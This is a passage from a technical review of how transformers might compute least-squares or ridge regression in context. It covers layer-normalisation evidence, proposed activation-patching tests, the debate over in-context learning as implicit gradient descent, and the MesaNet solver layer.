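*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* reports ten training runs of a network with two layers, two heads and four numbers per token. If a network used this trick, the factor by which layer normalisation rescales the hidden state should correlate with 1/V. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two runs, and it was 0.51 in the run with the lowest test error.

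The paper analyses one of the two runs with a high correlation. That run's test error was 0.00072, slightly worse than the best run's 0.00063. One entry of the final hidden states nearly reproduced the least-squares prediction, up to a scale factor and sign. Setting all other output weights to zero left the network's predictions close to the least-squares line, but not exactly on it. Division by layer normalisation thus accounted for most of the prediction in this run, and another, unexplained mechanism corrected the remaining error. The best run shows that networks can also solve the task without relying much on this division.

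*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) repeated the experiment with a mask that keeps the query out of the averages over the prompt. The correlation again exceeded 0.9 in two of ten runs, and one of these had the lowest error of all, at 0.000058. A linear combination of the terms in the least-squares formula and a few related terms explained 99.997% of the variance of this network's output. The network was trained to output the least-squares prediction, so this close fit mostly shows that training succeeded.

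The query's token supplied almost the entire slope term, while the tokens for the pairs supplied most of the constant. Both contributions also contained terms that are not in the formula. For example, the average output divided by V had a coefficient of 0.722 in one and −0.720 in the other, so the two almost cancelled. The network seems to use the predicted division, but it arranges the rest of the calculation differently from the hand-built version.

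Hagiwara's comparison with gradient descent shows that the network's final error alone cannot rule out four gradient steps. Four steps of size 0.5 gave an error of 0.000061, almost the same as the network's. The error was about twice as large with a step size of 0.45 and five times as large with 0.55. The network probably did not take four such steps, because Hagiwara's construction for gradient descent needs three layers for just two steps.

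### What existing interventions have tested

Several of these experiments intervene on the network, but they act on whole components. Lutz and colleagues removed attention heads, Hagiwara's earlier experiment removed output weights, and von Oswald and colleagues replaced softmax layers. Guo and colleagues reused the upper layers of a trained network on ordinary linear problems.

Zhao describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching in the right internal state restores the behaviour, removing the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects carry over to new prompts. Of these results, the regression studies have mainly produced simpler replacements. None of the experiments described here changes a decoded regularised inverse or preconditioned query and checks whether the prediction moves as the ridge formula requires.

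Researchers have used the necessary technique, patching, on related models. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) applies it to transformers for symbolic regression, which output a formula that fits the data. Patching replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, either with its average over a dataset or with values from altered versions of each equation. This can show which components matter for choosing an operation such as a sine, but these models do not perform the linear regression studied here.

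### Patching the preconditioned query

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a network into another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes using the term as a synonym for "interchange intervention". Copying a whole hidden state would be too crude here because the state may also contain the current prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a narrower version, subspace patching, which changes only the directions that researchers believe encode a particular quantity. A probe for the preconditioned query could supply those directions.

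In the two-point example with λ = 1, the preconditioned query is (0.2, 0.4), the moment vector is (4, 3) and the prediction is 2. In a second prompt, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have outputs 1 and 0. For the same query, (1, 1), the preconditioned query is now (0.5, 0.5) and the prediction is 0.5. A researcher would copy only the preconditioned query from the second prompt into the first.

If the network uses this vector as the formula does, the first prompt's prediction should become

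0.5·4 + 0.5·3 = 3.5.

If the prediction stays at 2, the edited directions had no effect at that layer. If it moves to 0.5, the patch has probably carried over the second prompt's answer. A useful control is a prompt with the same inputs as the first but different outputs. Its preconditioned query is identical to the first prompt's, so the patch should leave the prediction unchanged.

Changing λ gives a finer test. The preconditioned query is (0, 1) for λ = 0 and about (0.16, 0.21) for λ = 3, so the prediction should move from 2 at λ = 1 to 3 at λ = 0 or 1.26 at λ = 3. However, a network trained at one noise level may never produce these vectors for this prompt, and writing them into the hidden state could disrupt later layers just because the state is unfamiliar. A smaller change, such as raising λ from 1 to 1.5, is safer and should lower the prediction to 1.74.

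Another test replaces the preconditioned query, (XᵀX)⁻¹x, with its average over prompts. For 40 noise-free pairs in 20 dimensions and a fixed query x, this average is x/19. If the network combined this average with each prompt's own moment vector, its squared error would be about 3.5 times the error from always predicting zero. The average is too large for most prompts because a few small eigenvalues of XᵀX dominate it. A much smaller rise in error would suggest that the network does not use the preconditioned query in this way, or that it has another way to compute the answer.

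The result of a patch also depends on how many layers follow it. Richardson iteration corrects its own errors, so later layers would gradually undo the change. With steps of size 0.4, the patched prediction in the example would be 3.5 if no steps remained, and 1.3, 2.3 or 1.86 if one, two or three remained. A patch in an early layer could therefore have almost no effect on the final prediction even though the network uses the preconditioned query.

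The rescaling method would react differently because it keeps the unsolved part of the query in the hidden state, and later layers process an edit to that part as if it belonged to the original query. In the two-point example with λ = 0, where the OLS weights are (1, 2), adding (0.3, 0.1) to this part would raise the final prediction by 0.3 + 2·0.1 = 0.5 at any layer, provided enough layers follow for the method to converge. Repeating the same edit at different layers could therefore distinguish the two methods even when their unedited predictions agree.

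## Does any of this hold in language models?

Language models can fit a line to the numbers in a prompt, but there is no good evidence about whether they do this with ridge regression. Researchers have mainly debated a broader claim, that in-context learning is a hidden form of gradient descent, and they have tested it on text classification. Other researchers have built a ridge solver into language models by hand. Those models work well, but they provide little evidence about how ordinary transformers work.

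### What changes with text

The networks in the previous sections received exact numbers and trained on squared error. A language model receives tokens, so a number such as 12.75 may be split into several tokens. It outputs a probability for each possible next token, and its training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability it gave to the correct one. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) points out that neither the tokens nor the loss directly encodes the distance between numbers.

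Suppose the correct answer is 2 and a model gives it a probability of 0.5. The cross-entropy is the same whether the model puts the other 0.5 on 3 or on 9, but the expected squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 24.5 in the second. Cross-entropy would still favour answers centred on the ridge prediction if every prompt came from a Gaussian regression task, but training on ordinary text doesn't guarantee this.

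Price lists, sports results and laboratory tables share neither a noise variance nor a prior variance for the weights, so no single λ is ideal for all of them. The ideal λ also depends on the units. Converting the inputs from metres to centimetres multiplies them by 100, so ridge regression needs a λ 10,000 times as large to make the same predictions. A language model may still have an effective λ for one kind of prompt, but researchers would have to measure it before building a probe around it.

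The right target for a probe also depends on how the model represents numbers. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) fitted probes to the hidden states of LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses a similar method. Both train probes to predict a number's base-2 logarithm, which the researchers chose to keep the range manageable. If a model worked with logarithms, it could multiply an input by an output by adding their logarithms, but summing the products into a moment vector would be harder. A researcher would also have to guess whether the model fits an intercept, whether it rescales the inputs, and which of a number's tokens holds the result.

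### The case for implicit gradient descent

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt. (Fine-tuning means further training that changes the weights.) Their argument starts from a linear layer with weights W. Gradient descent on examples xᵢ with error signals eᵢ adds the matrix Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ to W, so the layer's output for a new input x becomes

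Wx + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x).

The sum is linear attention with the examples as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues use this equivalence to interpret attention as a weight update. If attention had no softmax, attending to the examples in a prompt would have the same effect as adding a matrix to the layer's weights, with the value vectors in the role of the error signals.

The algebra holds for any weights, including random ones, so it cannot show that the value vectors are useful error signals. In the two-point example, using the outputs 1 and 3 as values gives the update (4, 3), which is the direction of gradient descent from zero. Using −1 and −3 instead would give (−4, −3), which makes the fit worse, but the equation would describe that layer equally well.

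The case therefore depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets, four of them about sentiment or subjectivity. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on those examples. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, taking one step per example in prompt order.

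In-context learning correctly answered about 86% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. Much of this overlap follows from accuracy alone. In-context learning averaged 75.5% accuracy in the smaller model, so it would have answered about three-quarters of these cases correctly even if its successes were unrelated to fine-tuning's.

The changes the two methods made to the attention layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with almost zero for random changes.

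### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in that similarity score. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. This leaves part of the original output in both differences, which makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 if each has a squared length three times that of the original output. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

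They then ran the comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context. Averaged over the five datasets they report for this test, the score for attention outputs was 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. The score for changes in attention weights was higher for the trained model, at 0.22 compared with 0.15. This baseline therefore removes the evidence from attention outputs but only weakens the evidence from attention weights.

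Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that a layer in a forward pass can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas the gradient for that layer depends on later layers too. They designed a variant of gradient descent that updates each layer from its own intermediate prediction. Its average scores, 0.167 for attention outputs and 0.336 for attention weights, were higher than those of ordinary fine-tuning but still low. The variant also made larger updates, which may account for some of the gain.

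They point out that their results do not apply to the regression studies. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model's own weights, while the regression studies concern a small linear model that exists only in the hidden states.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) challenged both versions. They first objected that most of the supporting evidence comes from hand-built weights or from networks trained directly on the regression task. This evidence shows that a transformer can run gradient descent, but they see no reason to assume that training on text teaches it to do so.

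They also compared the hand-built weights with real ones. In one construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weak, because rotating the hidden states can fill a sparse matrix with nonzero entries without changing what the network computes.

Changing the order of the examples is a better test, because full-batch gradient descent and ridge regression both give the same result for any order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied more across orders than they did after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used optimisers that process examples one at a time. Deutch and colleagues reply that sequential gradient descent is also sensitive to order. This is true, but the comparison with those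 optimisers already addresses part of their objection.

The result is evidence against an exact ridge regression solver, but not against an approximate one. In a causal transformer, early pairs are processed with less context than late ones, so the predictions of a network with too few layers to correct for this would depend on the order of the pairs. Shuffling the pairs in numerical prompts and comparing the predictions would be an easy way to measure the size of this effect.

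Shen and colleagues then compared the ten most probable output tokens under in-context learning and fine-tuning, using four datasets and one to eight examples. Two in-context runs with different example orders agreed with each other more than either did with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, as a stand-in for the hidden linear model, gave similar results. This does not really test the regression account, in which the fitted weights are temporary and never enter the stored matrices. Fine-tuning for 200 passes over at most eight examples also risks overfitting. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

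Another problem with all of these classification tasks is that the examples may only indicate which task to perform, since a language model has already learned what positive and negative reviews look like. Prior knowledge cannot supply the answer when regression weights are random, so numerical prompts are a better test of whether a model learns from the pairs.

### Tests on numerical prompts

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) gave Claude 3, GPT-4 and DBRX input-output pairs as text. The models' predictions rivalled those of supervised methods such as linear regression and gradient boosting, on both linear and nonlinear problems. The nonlinear results suggest that the models do more than fit a linear rule to the raw inputs, though they could still be fitting one to features they compute themselves. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers inputs with one to four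 dimensions and up to 49 pairs, and tells the model in the prompt that the data may be noisy.

Comparing errors in this way tests only whether the models are accurate. Researchers could also measure a model's implied weights and effective λ, using queries that do not appear among the pairs. In the two-point example, a model that answers 3 for the input (1, 1) could be using OLS or copying the 3 that appears beside that input.

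*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes a plan for a direct test on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The model would be given random linear problems, and its mean squared error compared with that of one gradient step and of GD++, which rescales the inputs at each layer. The paper reports no results for TinyLlama, so it adds no evidence. Even with results, it would have been hard to identify an algorithm, because the design has no OLS or ridge baseline and compares average errors instead of individual predictions. The project is small, and most of its experiments train a single matrix to classify points. Its tests of GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model also involve only classification.

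Nobody appears to have published a probe for the regularised inverse, or for the preconditioned query, in a language model trained on text. The closest experiment is in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), which probes for the difference that must be added to the last number in a sequence to get the next one. Linear probes recovered this difference well across the layers. If the difference is constant, it is the slope of a line through the sequence, which is a very simple regression weight. But if the sequence has no noise, the model can get the slope by subtracting any two neighbouring numbers, so it doesn't need to compute an inverse.

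The probes had 4,096 weights per target and were fitted without a penalty on only 4,500 training examples. If the hidden states were Gaussian, such a fit would multiply the unexplained variance on new data by about 11. Good scores are therefore more impressive than they look, but the control with shuffled targets would have an R² of about −10, which exaggerates the gap between real and shuffled targets. A penalised probe would make the comparison fairer.

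### Building the solver into a layer

Von Oswald and colleagues took a different approach and designed an attention layer, the mesa-layer, that solves a ridge problem at every token. For keys k, values v and a query q, each head computes

(Σ vkᵀ)(Σ kkᵀ + λI)⁻¹q,

where the sums run over the tokens so far. This is the ridge formula with keys as inputs and values as outputs. Each head learns its own λ during training. When λ is very large, the inverse is close to I/λ and the layer reduces to linear attention with a smaller output.

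The first version used Sherman–Morrison updates, which made training slow and worked badly with forgetting, where a gate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the influence of old tokens. In these updates, the gate also shrinks the regularisation strength λ. With γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the original λ would be left after 500 tokens, and the inverse could become numerically unstable.

In the MesaNet paper, von Oswald and colleagues fixed both problems by storing the two sums separately:

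G ← γG + βvkᵀ and H ← γH + βkkᵀ.

Here β is a second gate, which controls how strongly each new token counts. The output is G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where Λ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Λ stays the same at every token, so forgetting no longer weakens it. The layer finds the preconditioned query with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that chooses each direction and step size from the remaining error. For the two-point example with λ = 1, the first estimate is (0.286, 0.286) and the second is exactly (0.2, 0.4). The main operation in each step is a form of linear attention, so a chip can process many tokens in parallel.

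The models normally used 30 solver steps. When the researchers let the solver stop once its error was small enough, it took about nine steps on average, with no loss in performance. In almost every layer, one or two heads had to solve problems whose condition number grew as the text got longer, while the other heads' problems stayed easy to solve.

### Results on language

The researchers trained the billion-parameter MesaNet on 50 billion tokens of text and compared it with other models of the same size. They changed only the layer that moves information between tokens and tuned the learning rate for each model. The first measure in the table is perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

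| Layer | Perplexity on government reports | Reasoning over longer contexts | Recall from the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 9.99 | 44.3 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.88 | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 9.80 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Softmax attention | 9.69 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

With zero solver steps, MesaNet would be gated linear attention, so comparing the first and third rows shows what the solver adds. The solver lowers perplexity by about 2% and improves all three accuracies, but needs much more computation. Gated DeltaNet takes one gradient-like step per token instead of solving the whole problem. MesaNet did worse than the softmax transformer on translation from examples, though it led on unscrambling words.

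MesaNet's limited memory plausibly explains the large gap in recall. The keys have 128 entries, so one head's linear map can store at most 128 independent keys exactly, whereas softmax attention can look up any of the 2,048 tokens in the training context. MesaNet predicted better than the transformer over roughly the first 500 tokens, but worse later in the text.

### Why this is weak evidence about ordinary transformers

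Von Oswald and colleagues proposed the original mesa-layer partly to test their theory. They reasoned that if a transformer approximates least squares over many layers, a layer that solves the problem in one step should improve performance. On their synthetic sequences, a network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer beat the seven-layer softmax transformer. But least squares is a good method for those sequences, so a built-in solver would help regardless of what the ordinary transformer computes.

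The same reasoning fails for text, because adding a solver would also be expected to help if ordinary transformers had nothing like one. The differences in recall and position suggest that softmax transformers do not simply behave like MesaNets. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic sequences are far from language.

A MesaNet does not necessarily do ridge regression on the numbers in its prompt either. Its keys and values are vectors it learned in order to predict text, and they may not correspond to the inputs and outputs of a problem the user has written down.

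MesaNet may be more useful for testing probes. Each head computes a preconditioned query, but the layer passes on only the product of that vector with G. A probe on the hidden states could therefore miss the preconditioned query even though the model is known to compute it. Running the same probe on the matching model with gated linear attention, which has no solver, would show how often the probe falsely detects one.
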